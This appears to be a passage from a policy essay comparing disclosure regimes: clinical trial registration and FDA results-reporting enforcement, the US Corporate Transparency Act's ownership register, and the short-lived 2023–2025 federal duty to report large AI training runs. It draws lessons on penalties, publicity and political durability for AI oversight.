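To register a trial, its sponsor (the company, university or hospital responsible for it) enters it on a public list, ideally before the first patient joins. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* lists what an entry must contain, including the treatment, the hypothesis, the outcomes to be measured, the number of patients and the funding source. Bhatt (2008), in *Registration of clinical trials*, recalls that drug companies and researchers resisted at first because they feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition. A rival can learn from an entry which drug a company is testing and roughly when it expects results.

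Reporting the results can do a sponsor more damage. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, concealed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts. *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an *Undark* magazine article that the Good Men Project reprinted in 2026, describes the case and quotes researchers on why sponsors stay silent. Till Bruckner, who campaigns for trial reporting, said that listed companies have every reason to hide evidence that a medicine works less well than believed. Academics have less to hide but also little to gain from reporting, since journals are less keen on trials that found no effect, and researchers often change jobs before writing them up.

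Failing to report trial results harms doctors and patients. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs. Among trials that the 2007 statute did not cover, all 72 with positive results were published without a misleading interpretation. Of the other 29, ten went unpublished and seven were published with a misleading interpretation, so a doctor could find an honest account of only 12. Unreported results also harm other researchers, who may repeat a study that has already failed and cannot pool its data with their own.

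Grossman's buyer treats a seller's silence as bad news. A doctor can treat unreported trial results the same way only if the doctor knows that the trial took place. Registration lists the trial publicly with an expected end date, so anyone can see when its results are missing.

### The journal editors' condition

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run leading medical journals, announced that those journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. According to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, a trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before its first patient enrolled, and a trial already under way had until 13 September 2005. *The ICMJE and URM* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov was the only register that met the editors' conditions in 2004. The US National Library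 of Medicine runs it, and anyone can search it free of charge.

The publication condition influenced sponsors when most of them still hoped their trials would succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company values a journal article about a successful trial at $200,000 and gives the trial a 40 percent chance of success. Registering at the start, which takes only a short form, is then worth $80,000 on average. Once the trial has failed, the company no longer wants the article, so the condition would give it no reason to register. Notice of a training run is also due before the developer knows how good the model will be, so a similar condition could work there if developers had something comparable to lose.

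Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who worked at the register, counted its entries before and after the deadline. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, they found that the total rose 73 percent, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October.

The count included no comparison group of trials that the editors' rule did not affect, so it cannot by itself separate the rule's effect from that of other changes. The paroxetine affair had embarrassed the industry, and the World Health Organization had endorsed registration. But the timing suggests that the editors' rule caused the rise. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese register, also found a peak in new entries around September 2005 and attributed it mainly to the editors' announcement. General concern about hidden data would probably not have produced a rush in the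 same month in two countries.

The Japanese figures also show why the American increase may overstate the lasting effect. After the peak, new entries in Japan fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. Sponsors had registered a backlog of trials already under way to meet the deadline, which they could do only once. A count that ends in October 2005 combines this backlog with any permanent change in behaviour.

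A count of entries also doesn't show how many trials were never registered. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 finding that 28 percent of trials in the ten general and specialty journals with the highest impact were unregistered. A broader search of the medical literature found that 39 percent were. The editors had to enforce their own rule by rejecting papers they might have liked to print. They also had to prevent sponsors from submitting entries that met the requirement in form only. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* quotes their warning that they would treat an entry with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate.

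### The duty to report results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a legal duty for many US trials. It also required results to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of the trial's primary completion date, which is roughly when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. The Act covers most trials of drugs and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not the earliest drug trials or small feasibility studies of devices. A regulation known as the Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017, clarified which trials the Act covers and when their results are due.

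A sponsor that fails to report may face a public notice of noncompliance, the loss of federal grant money and a fine. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's summary, puts the fine at up to $10,000 for all the violations decided in one proceeding. If the sponsor has not reported within 30 days of a notice, it may owe up to $10,000 more for each additional day. Inflation had raised the daily maximum to $12,103 by 2020, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

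Because the daily fine starts only after a notice, a sponsor that cares only about money does best to wait for one. If it is 400 days late when the notice arrives and then reports within 30 days, it owes at most $10,000. If it ignores the notice and reports 100 days after that 30-day deadline, it may owe another $1 million. Pretyman had objected to the same defect in the House of Lords version of the British business names bill.

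Campaigners have calculated much larger sums. *Transforming Clinical Trial Results Reporting in the United States*, by Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), says that 17 years after the Act passed, the FDA had failed to collect $62 billion in fines. The *Undark* article gives a later estimate of more than $120 billion. These totals are better read as a measure of how late the reports are than as money owed, because the FDA sent hardly any of the notices that start the daily fine.

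### How many sponsors report

Compliance was low at first. *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* identified 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the Act probably covered. Sponsors had reported results within 12 months of the trial's end for 13.4 percent of them.

The best-known study of the period after the Final Rule, by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, appeared in the *Lancet* in January 2020. They downloaded the register's data on 16 September 2019, used its fields to identify the trials that the law covered, and found 4,209 whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9 percent), and had reported results for 63.8 percent, whether on time or late. The researchers also checked monthly archived copies of the register from March 2018 onward and found no improvement after July of that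 year. CRSToday Europe's *Study Finds Fewer Than Half of US Clinical Trials Complied* (2020) notes that universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule more often than companies did, and that trials backed by the US government were the least likely to have their results reported on time.

The share of results arriving on time then stayed at roughly 37 to 41 percent a year until 2022. More sponsors report eventually. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 percent of overdue trials very likely covered by the rules had no results on the register. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), from the campaign group Bruckner founded, contrasts this with an independent tracker's estimate of 21.5 percent. Results still arrive slowly even for drugs that reach the market. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* found that the average time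 from completion to public results exceeded one year throughout 2016 to 2023 and reached 1,226 days for clinical trials in 2020. Some of that delay is lawful because the rules allow extensions.

### Why results are missing more often than registrations

One explanation is that reporting results takes more work than registering a trial. A registration describes a plan that the researchers have already written. Gottfried (2026) explains in *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* that to report results, a sponsor has to fill in tables on the flow of participants, their characteristics, every primary and secondary outcome, the statistical tests and the adverse events. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires both steps for the trials it funds. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that between 2019 and 2022 researchers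 registered up to 16 to 18 percent of these trials late, but posted only about half of the results on time.

The comparison holds the funder constant, but not what researchers gain by complying. Researchers who skip registration may lose a publication, whereas those who skip the results tables can still publish an article. The difference between the two rates therefore reflects the journals' registration requirement as well as the workload, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

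The record of large companies supports the workload explanation. If sponsors stayed silent mainly to hide bad news, companies should be worse at reporting than universities, because bad news can hurt their sales. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, then a senior FDA official, cited recent research that found large companies are generally better at it. He attributed this to their regulatory affairs departments. Universities often had no system for reporting. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* cites an earlier survey in which 43 percent of academic organisations had a policy on registration and 35 percent had one on reporting results.

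Companies also have to go back to the FDA whenever they want a drug approved, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. In the study of neuropsychiatric drugs, sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the Act covered, without a single fine and mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval. They had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that it did not cover. But the 41 covered trials were of drugs that had succeeded, and 35 of them had positive results, so their sponsors had little to hide.

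Unclear rules account for part of the early failure. The rate of on-time reporting was about three times as high in the *Lancet* study as in the study of trials from 2008 to 2012, though the two studies selected their trials differently. NIH told the news service RAPS that the increase was probably due to the Final Rule, which clarified the definitions and dates. Research by Tidmarsh and colleagues also found an improvement after the rule, especially in NIH-funded trials. Confusion explains less of the later failure, because more than half of the results were still late more than two years after the rule.

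Nobody can measure how much the lack of fines contributed, because there has never been a period with fines for comparison. The duty seems to have some effect even without them, since sponsors of the neuropsychiatric drugs reported every trial that the Act covered and few of those it didn't. The covered trials were also more recent, so the law may not account for the whole difference.

### A fine that the FDA has never imposed

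The FDA first sends a preliminary notice asking the sponsor to correct a possible violation, and it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance if the sponsor does not. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement table still listed eight in July 2026, and its column for fines was empty. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October, which would bring the total to at least ten if both were formal notices. The FDA has never collected a fine from a sponsor for missing results.

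The expected penalty has therefore been close to nothing. In March 2026 the FDA identified more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. Even if each of the eight formal notices had led to a $1 million fine, the fines would have averaged less than $2,700 across those trials.

UAEM petitioned the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored a formal notice. The FDA (2024) rejected both requests. It said it prefers letters because, to impose a fine, it has to gather evidence, find witnesses and prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative judge. The sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and after that to a federal court. Staff must first read confidential documents to check that the law covers the trial, because no software can do this reliably. The FDA said these staff have other work that may protect patients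 more directly, such as following up inspections of trials.

It also argued that the missing information matters less than campaigners think. It said it concentrates on trials of unapproved products because, for an approved drug, the label and the FDA's published reviews are more thorough than the summary on the register. That is a reasonable way to choose cases, but it does not help other researchers who want the results of a particular trial.

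The FDA's argument about cost is strong for any single case, but it leaves out the effect on other sponsors. Thornton and colleagues found that news of one firm's penalty prompted others to check their own compliance. The FDA would not have to fine thousands of sponsors to get that effect. But the longer it waits, the harder the first case becomes. A sponsor facing a fine could say that thousands of others had done the same without being penalized, which is what Lord Sumner expected an unregistered trader to tell the magistrates.

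The courts may also have weakened the threat of fines while the FDA left it unused. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own tribunal, because the defendant was entitled to a jury. MedPath's *FDA Increases Scrutiny on Clinical Trial Data Reporting* suggests that the ruling may similarly limit the FDA's power to impose fines.

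### Letters and public lists

Sponsors often comply when they receive an individual letter. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes the first formal notice, which went to Acceleron Pharma in 2021. The company had published the results of a cancer drug trial behind a paywall in 2019 but added them to the public register only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen, whose eye drug had missed its main targets, submitted its results within its notice's 30-day deadline. By December 2023, the FDA had resolved all five cases in which it had sent a formal notice.

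Most of the 232 preliminary notices never led to a formal one, which is consistent with the FDA's claim that preliminary notices are very effective. However, the FDA also closed some cases without getting any trial results, for example because the company no longer existed. The preliminary notices also reached too few sponsors to change the overall reporting rate much. A comparison of on-time reporting before and after the Acceleron notice found a rise of less than two percentage points.

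Outsiders have tried publicity instead. The Bennett Institute at Oxford, where DeVito works, runs a tracker that names the sponsor of each overdue trial, ranks sponsors and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. The institute can do this because the trials are already on a public register. To build a similar list of unreported training runs, someone would first have to learn that the runs had taken place.

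*FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* describes how UAEM used the tracker's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records, whose compliance then rose on average. Sponsors chosen for an unusually bad record tend to improve somewhat anyway, so the campaign may not have caused all of the rise. The monthly figures in the *Lancet* study are less encouraging, because on-time reporting did not improve while the tracker was already naming late sponsors.

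Europe's drug regulator went further than the FDA had by emailing reminders to investigators whose results were missing. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* says that reporting then increased substantially, even for very old trials, although the regulator could not legally enforce the duty to report. Reporting increased most in countries whose national regulators also sent reminders. The article argues for the same policy in the United States. It does not rule out other causes for the increase, but its account fits evidence that many sponsors miss the deadline through ignorance or poor organisation. A reminder can correct that at almost no cost, but it would do much less to persuade a company that had decided to hide a dangerous result.

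On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It told *Undark* that, with its existing resources, automated email would have more effect than reviewing each case. DeVito welcomed the reminders but worried that they might not be repeated, and Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the UAEM petition, feared that they would be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED planned to request the list of recipients, check which had since reported, and publicly name those that had not.

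## The register of company owners in the United States

The Corporate Transparency Act, which the US Congress enacted on 1 January 2021, required companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, who owned them. The owners of more than 30 million businesses could face daily fines and prison if they did not comply. In March 2025, before most American companies had reached a binding deadline, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the requirement against any American company.

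### Which companies had to report

Congress found that most or all American states let people form a company without naming its real owners. An investigator who traces stolen money to a company may therefore find that its only recorded owner is another company, which a third company owns.

The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*, applied to corporations, limited liability companies and similar businesses created by filing a document with a state, and to foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. Each had to identify its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over it or held at least 25 percent of it. The Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026) lists what the company had to send for each owner: name, date of birth, address, and the number and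 an image of a passport or similar document.

The law had 23 exemptions, many of them for businesses that already answered to a regulator, such as banks, insurers and listed companies. Another exemption covered companies with an office in the United States, more than 20 full-time employees there and more than $5 million in annual receipts. This exemption fit the law's purpose, because a company that exists only to hide money has few staff and little declared income. But millions of honest small firms also have few staff and little income, so a bakery with three employees, for example, had to file.

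### What a small firm got for filing

An ordinary small firm gained nothing by filing. Its limited liability came from the state that incorporated it and did not depend on reporting to FinCEN. The database was confidential, so the firm could not use its filing to reassure customers or suppliers. British banks had once given firms a reason to register by asking for a certificate. But American banks already had to ask businesses who owned them when they opened an account, so a firm that filed was giving the government names its bank already had. Congress wanted banks to be able to check those names against FinCEN's records, but FinCEN had left bank access to a later phase.

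FinCEN estimated the labour cost of initial reports at $21.7 billion in the first year, a figure it repeated in the Federal Register's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). That is about $670 for each of the 32.6 million companies it expected to file. Firms with complicated ownership had more to do. Thomas Niederkofler, whose property investment firm filed dozens of reports, complained in CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025) that deciding who had "substantial control" required judgment and that FinCEN had given too little guidance. Filers also had to deal with fraud. The inspector general received 13 complaints about apparent attempts to trick them out of money or information, 12 of which seemed to involve one scheme that used a fake government organisation or official-looking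 forms.

Congress could have tied the duty to something founders wanted. If states had refused to incorporate a company until it named its owners, founders would have supplied the names to get limited liability, and FinCEN would have needed fines mainly for false reports and unreported later changes. The Act told the Treasury to collect the information through existing state procedures as far as practicable. FinCEN considered adding the questions to companies' annual filings, but decided that data collected through state and tribal authorities would be inconsistent and hard to process. It instead built a separate website, which companies had no reason to use except that the law required it.

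Congress ordered a change to procurement rules that would have required firms bidding for federal contracts above a certain value to disclose their owners. This would have given government contractors a strong incentive to disclose, but most small firms never bid for such contracts.

### Penalties for willful silence

A company owner who broke the reporting rules faced a civil penalty of up to $500 for each day the violation continued. A criminal court could add a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Inflation adjustments later raised the daily maximum to $591, the figure given in *Beneficial Ownership Information*, a guide from the Florida credit union Community First.

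At the original rate, the penalty for a year of not filing could reach $182,500. If filing cost $670 and brought no benefit, a firm that cared only about money would file when it thought its chance of paying that maximum was above about 0.4 percent. FinCEN also had a way to find companies that failed to file, which an official looking for secret training runs lacks. Every company required to report had filed papers with a state, so officials could have compared state lists with FinCEN's reports, though they would still have had to work out which of the missing companies were exempt.

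These penalties applied only to people who acted "willfully", which the Act defines as "the voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". FinCEN could not punish an owner who had never heard of the requirement, and it repeatedly said that it did not intend to pursue honest mistakes. The threat of penalties therefore depended on publicity, because each notice to owners about the duty made it harder for them to claim later that they hadn't known.

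The Act also had a safe harbour that spared people punishment if they voluntarily corrected an error within 90 days of filing, unless they had known that the report was wrong and had been trying to evade the law. It did not protect a company that had filed nothing. A firm that knowingly missed its deadline and then came forward would have been admitting its default, as late filers did under the British Act of 1916.

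The maximum penalties for leaking the information were higher than those for withholding it. Anyone who knowingly disclosed an owner's details without authority could be fined up to $250,000 or imprisoned for up to five years, with higher maximums if the leak was part of a larger crime.

### Court orders and moving deadlines

FinCEN began accepting reports on 1 January 2024. Companies formed that year had 90 days to file. Older companies, the great majority, had until 1 January 2025.

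Opponents argued that Congress had no constitutional power to impose the duty, since forming companies was a matter for the states. In March 2024 a federal court in Alabama agreed, but its order protected only the plaintiffs, who included a small business association, so everyone else still had to file. According to Bloomberg Law's *Oregon Business Owners Appeal Corporate Transparency Challenge* (2024), a judge in Oregon thought a similar challenge was unlikely to succeed because Congress could act to deter money laundering and the financing of terrorism.

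On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main deadline, a Texas court suspended the filing duty nationwide in *Texas Top Cop Shop*. An appeals panel restored it on 23 December, and FinCEN gave companies 13 more days. A different panel of the same court suspended it again on 26 December. On 7 January another Texas judge issued a separate nationwide order in *Smith v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, so when the Supreme Court lifted the *Top Cop Shop* order on 23 January, companies still did not have to file. The *Smith* order stopped applying on 18 February, and FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March for most companies.

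### How many companies filed

In November 2024, a FinCEN official said the bureau had received more than 6.5 million reports, according to The Tax Adviser's *BOI update 6.5 million of 32 million reports filed so far*. FinCEN later told CFO Brew that it had received 14.5 million as of 16 January 2025, including nearly 4.5 million since 3 December and about 800,000 since 2 January. These figures imply totals of about 10 million on 3 December and 13.7 million on 2 January.

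| Date | Position of companies formed before 2024 | Reports received | Share of 32.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Must file by 1 January | 6.5 million | 20% |
| 3 December 2024 | Court suspends the duty | About 10 million | 31% |
| 1 January 2025 | Original deadline passes during the suspension | About 13.7 million | 42% |
| 16 January 2025 | Duty still suspended | 14.5 million | 44% |
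| 31 December 2025 | Domestic companies exempt | 16 million | 49% |

The percentages are approximate and may overstate compliance, because a company that changes its address or owners can file more than one report. No useful figure exists for the 21 March deadline, because the Treasury had already dropped the duty for domestic companies by then. DLA Piper's *‘Tis the season and past time for a ho-ho-hum approach* (2024) reported on 2 December that 25 to 30 million businesses had yet to file. FinCEN's later totals imply fewer than 23 million, so the law firm probably used an older count.

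Older companies that hadn't filed by November had broken no rule, so the 20 percent filing rate at that point doesn't show mass disobedience. They gained nothing by filing early, and by waiting they could avoid the cost if a court struck the law down. The FinCEN official said the total number of reports was tracking the number of businesses created in 2024, which had the shorter deadline, but he didn't say how many of the reports came from them.

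Reports then arrived much faster. About 3.5 million came in during the few weeks before the *Top Cop Shop* order, and about 3.7 million more between that order and the new year. Once the original deadline had passed, the rate fell by more than half. The approaching deadline evidently made many owners act, but accountants and lawyers were also sending reminders in those weeks, and the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the threat of a fine and how much from the reminders.

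The many filings made while the duty was suspended are harder to explain. Although CFO Brew called them voluntary, few owners can have been sure that the suspension would last, and it did lapse for three days at Christmas. Sean Flynn, whose company sells filing software, said that some clients had spent months working out who controlled their businesses and wanted to be finished. They had already borne most of c, the cost of filing, so even a small chance that the penalties would return could make sending the form worthwhile. Other clients of his prepared their reports but held off filing them.

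Older companies never faced a firm deadline, so this evidence doesn't show how many would have obeyed one. FinCEN's final total cannot show that the penalties failed, and there is no sign that FinCEN ever fined a company for not filing.

### The exemption for American companies

By late February 2025 the government had got both nationwide orders lifted, and the reporting deadline was 21 March. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies. A Michigan court protected another group of plaintiffs the next day, but after the Treasury's announcement the ruling made little difference. On 26 March FinCEN published an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered there still had to report, but they did not have to name their American owners.

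Congress had allowed the Treasury Secretary to exempt a class of companies if reports from them would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful against crime. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to agree in writing, and they did. FinCEN said the change of president in January had led to a new judgment about whether the reports were useful enough to justify the burden. It stressed that most domestic companies affected were small and the vast majority were legitimate. It accepted that the exemption could help criminals, but expected the questions banks ask new customers to reduce that risk.

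The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, reversed the original decision in the Alabama case. Holland & Knight's *What Happened To FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act?* reports that the court found the Act within Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce and consistent with the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announced that the bureau would delete the information it held about Americans. A company that had rushed to file in December 2024 had therefore put effort into a report that the government would erase, while one that had waited had avoided that effort. An owner who waited now has a reason to do so again the next time Congress creates a similar duty.

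The government told the Supreme Court that the new rule might leave the challengers with nothing to sue about. *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told* (Pinner, 2026) reported that the National Small Business Association still wanted a ruling, because a future administration could otherwise apply the Act to domestic companies again. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general had asked the Court to hear the case. The Court declined on 5 October, which left the Eleventh Circuit's decision in place.

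On 27 October, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. They argue that the Treasury has in effect repealed an Act of Congress by regulation. By their figures, reported in Land Line's *BOI reporting*, the number of companies that must report has fallen from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000. They add that a foreign company can escape the remaining duty by setting up an American subsidiary. In late November 2026, while domestic companies remained exempt, Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* judged that the suit had made it much more likely that courts would have to decide the Act's future.

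### What brought the duty down

The change of government is the clearest cause of the Treasury's decision to drop the reporting duty. The courts had delayed the duty, but no nationwide order was blocking it at the time, and FinCEN cited the new president's policy of deregulation. The delay still mattered because it pushed the deadline past the inauguration. If the original deadline had held, the new administration would have inherited a register that was closer to complete, and an exemption would have saved small firms much less.

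Party politics does not explain all of the opposition. Congress enacted the law before President Biden took office, as part of a defence bill that President Trump had vetoed for unrelated reasons. In January 2025 it was unclear which side the new administration would take. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* nevertheless describes the Act as a holdover from "Biden-era efforts", and cites an estimated cost of nearly $30 billion over its first two years.

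The duty to report owners was burdensome because it covered so many companies. Lord Sumner had complained in 1916 that harmless traders would have to do the work of registering, and the Treasury gave much the same reason for exempting American companies. Foreign companies remained covered, with the same penalties, so they provide a rough comparison. FinCEN had about 15,000 reports from them by the end of 2025 and expected roughly 12,000 more a year. The daily fine and prison term were politically tolerable when they applied to this small group. But foreign companies also have less support in Congress, and FinCEN considered them a greater security risk, so their small number may not be the main reason the duty was kept for them.

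There is less evidence that the severity of the penalties caused the collapse. The main constitutional arguments concerned the power of Congress and the privacy of the information, and would have applied even if the penalty had been a $50 fine. FinCEN justified the exemption as a way to reduce paperwork. Severity probably did damage in combination with the number of people the law covered. When a law threatens millions of harmless people with prison, many of them will fear a form they would otherwise only have found annoying, and a politician can win their gratitude by abolishing it. Two weeks before the launch, one person wrote to the inspector general asking for a year's delay so that companies could learn the system before they faced civil and criminal consequences. A single complaint is weak evidence, and the law already protected such people by punishing only willful violations, but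 that protection would not have reassured everyone who had read about a two-year sentence.

Weak publicity made the conflict worse but did not decide it. FinCEN had published guides, held webinars and answered questions, and its contact centre had opened more than 355,000 inquiries by the end of 2025. Even so, four weeks before the deadline, more than 22 million companies had not filed. Some owners must have been unaware of the duty and others were waiting, but nobody seems to have measured how many were in each group. Either way, the lawsuits reached a critical stage when the number of people who stood to gain from stopping the law was at its highest.

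### How far this applies to AI developers

Much of this history does not apply to a duty to report training runs, because that duty would bind only a handful of companies. An official could telephone every developer likely to be covered. None of them could plausibly claim ignorance of the duty, so a willful violation would be easier to prove. The duty also would not face protests from millions of small business owners.

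Fines for failing to disclose training runs would have to be far larger, however. A small firm that failed to report its owners for a year risked a fine of $182,500, about a quarter of 1 percent of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate it costs to rent the computation for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A fine in proportion to a developer's means would be less likely to provoke a popular backlash than the one bakers and plumbers faced, because so few companies could incur it.

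A small group can still defeat a duty in court, and may do so more easily because a court order limited to the plaintiffs could cover most of the group. The Alabama order protected only the plaintiffs, so tens of millions of companies still had to file. If four or five frontier developers joined one lawsuit, a similar order could suspend almost the whole system. Their arguments would differ from those of the small businesses. A developer that sells its model across the country would struggle to deny that it takes part in interstate commerce, though it might rely on free speech instead.

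A requirement to disclose large AI training runs would face the same political risk as the register. An administration that dislikes a reporting duty can stop enforcing it in a day, and can exempt whole classes of companies if the statute allows it. A legislature could make that harder by specifying the covered developers in the statute and giving officials no general power to exempt them. It could also copy the register's heavy penalties for leaks, to keep developers' plans from their rivals. However, confidentiality would make it harder for outsiders to identify developers that fail to disclose. Outsiders could name clinical trial sponsors that reported late because the trial register was public, but they could not have done the same with FinCEN's confidential register.

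## The US federal reporting order for AI training, 2023 to 2025

For about a year, American AI developers had a federal duty to report their largest training runs. President Biden created it on 30 October 2023 in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions about artificial intelligence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so with a signature alone because Congress had never enacted the reporting duty, whereas the Treasury had to issue a rule to release American companies from the duty to name their owners.

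### What the order covered

Section 4.2, which appears in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two duties. The first applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The order used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Each company had to keep the government informed about:

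- training that was under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the company kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

The relevant tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Until a federal standards agency had written guidance on testing, a company had to describe only the tests it had chosen to run, so a company that ran none had no results to report.

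The order left the Secretary to define which models the reporting duty covered. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. At the price Heim and Koessler used, renting enough computation for 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

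The second duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, even if they trained nothing on it. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, for machines in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. A cluster at that threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days at full speed. It would need about 320,000 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example, but 20,000 of them could do the same run in half a year. Reports from cluster owners might expose a run that its developer had not reported, but the owner of the smaller cluster would not have had to file one.

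### The Defense Production Act

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports from anyone when they are necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of how well American industry can support national defence. Anyone who willfully fails to report faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Anyone who willfully leaks confidential answers faces the same maximum penalties.

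The fine was too small to influence a frontier developer. Commerce later estimated that a permanent version of the duty would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, an average of at least 333 hours each. At an illustrative cost of $200 an hour, a company would spend about $67,000 a year on reports, before counting any risk to its secrets. Four convictions in a year, one for each quarterly report, would cost it at most $40,000 in fines. A developer had more reason to worry about the prison term, which one of its executives would have to serve, and about a court order forcing it to file.

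Lawyers disagreed about whether the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, could support a standing duty to report. In *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argued that Biden had stretched the Act too far. Earlier presidents had used it to secure supplies such as minerals, oil and ventilators. In her view, AI was not scarce, and the order collected information about AI but did not increase its supply. Mehra accepted that section 705 was a plausible basis for the disclosure requirements. But reports under that section have to help administer the rest of the Act, and she thought officials wanted these reports mainly to prepare future regulation.

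Commerce argued the opposite in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It said that makers of military aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI models, so the government needed to know which companies could supply the most advanced models, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them.

The wording of section 705 favours Commerce. Congress authorised studies of industrial capacity without requiring a shortage, and section 4.2 of the order refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. The passages about discrimination, labelling and lost jobs that Mehra quotes against the order come from its general statements of purpose. Her objection is stronger against a duty with no end date, which looks more like regulation than a study. She also suggests that courts might demand clearer authority from Congress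 for a measure of great economic or political significance. It would be hard to show that 5,000 hours of paperwork had that significance, although she argues that compliance could also delay products. No court ruled on the question before the order ended.

### The survey of January 2024

Commerce began collecting information before it had written a rule. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the plan at an event at Stanford, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days after the survey went out, the White House listed it among the order's achievements in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions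 Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), and wrote that developers now had to share safety test results and other vital information.

An official who sends a survey to named companies can easily see which ones have not replied. A name missing from the British register of business names was much harder to interpret. But the bureau could send surveys only to companies it already knew about.

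Companies responded to the bureau's survey. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that it had collected the information the order called for, and it planned not to make companies that had completed the survey repeat their answers. It never published the companies' names. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in July 2024, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, said the bureau's surveys under the Act were "highly confidential and bespoke" (*Advancing National Security Through Export Controls*, 2026). Two days before the hearing, Holmes had requested copies of the reports under the Freedom of Information Act (*AI disclosures*, 2024).

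There may have been very few finished training runs to report. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It cited a public list from Epoch AI, an independent research group, for the second claim, although it already had the confidential survey answers. Most of those answers probably concerned plans, security and computing clusters.

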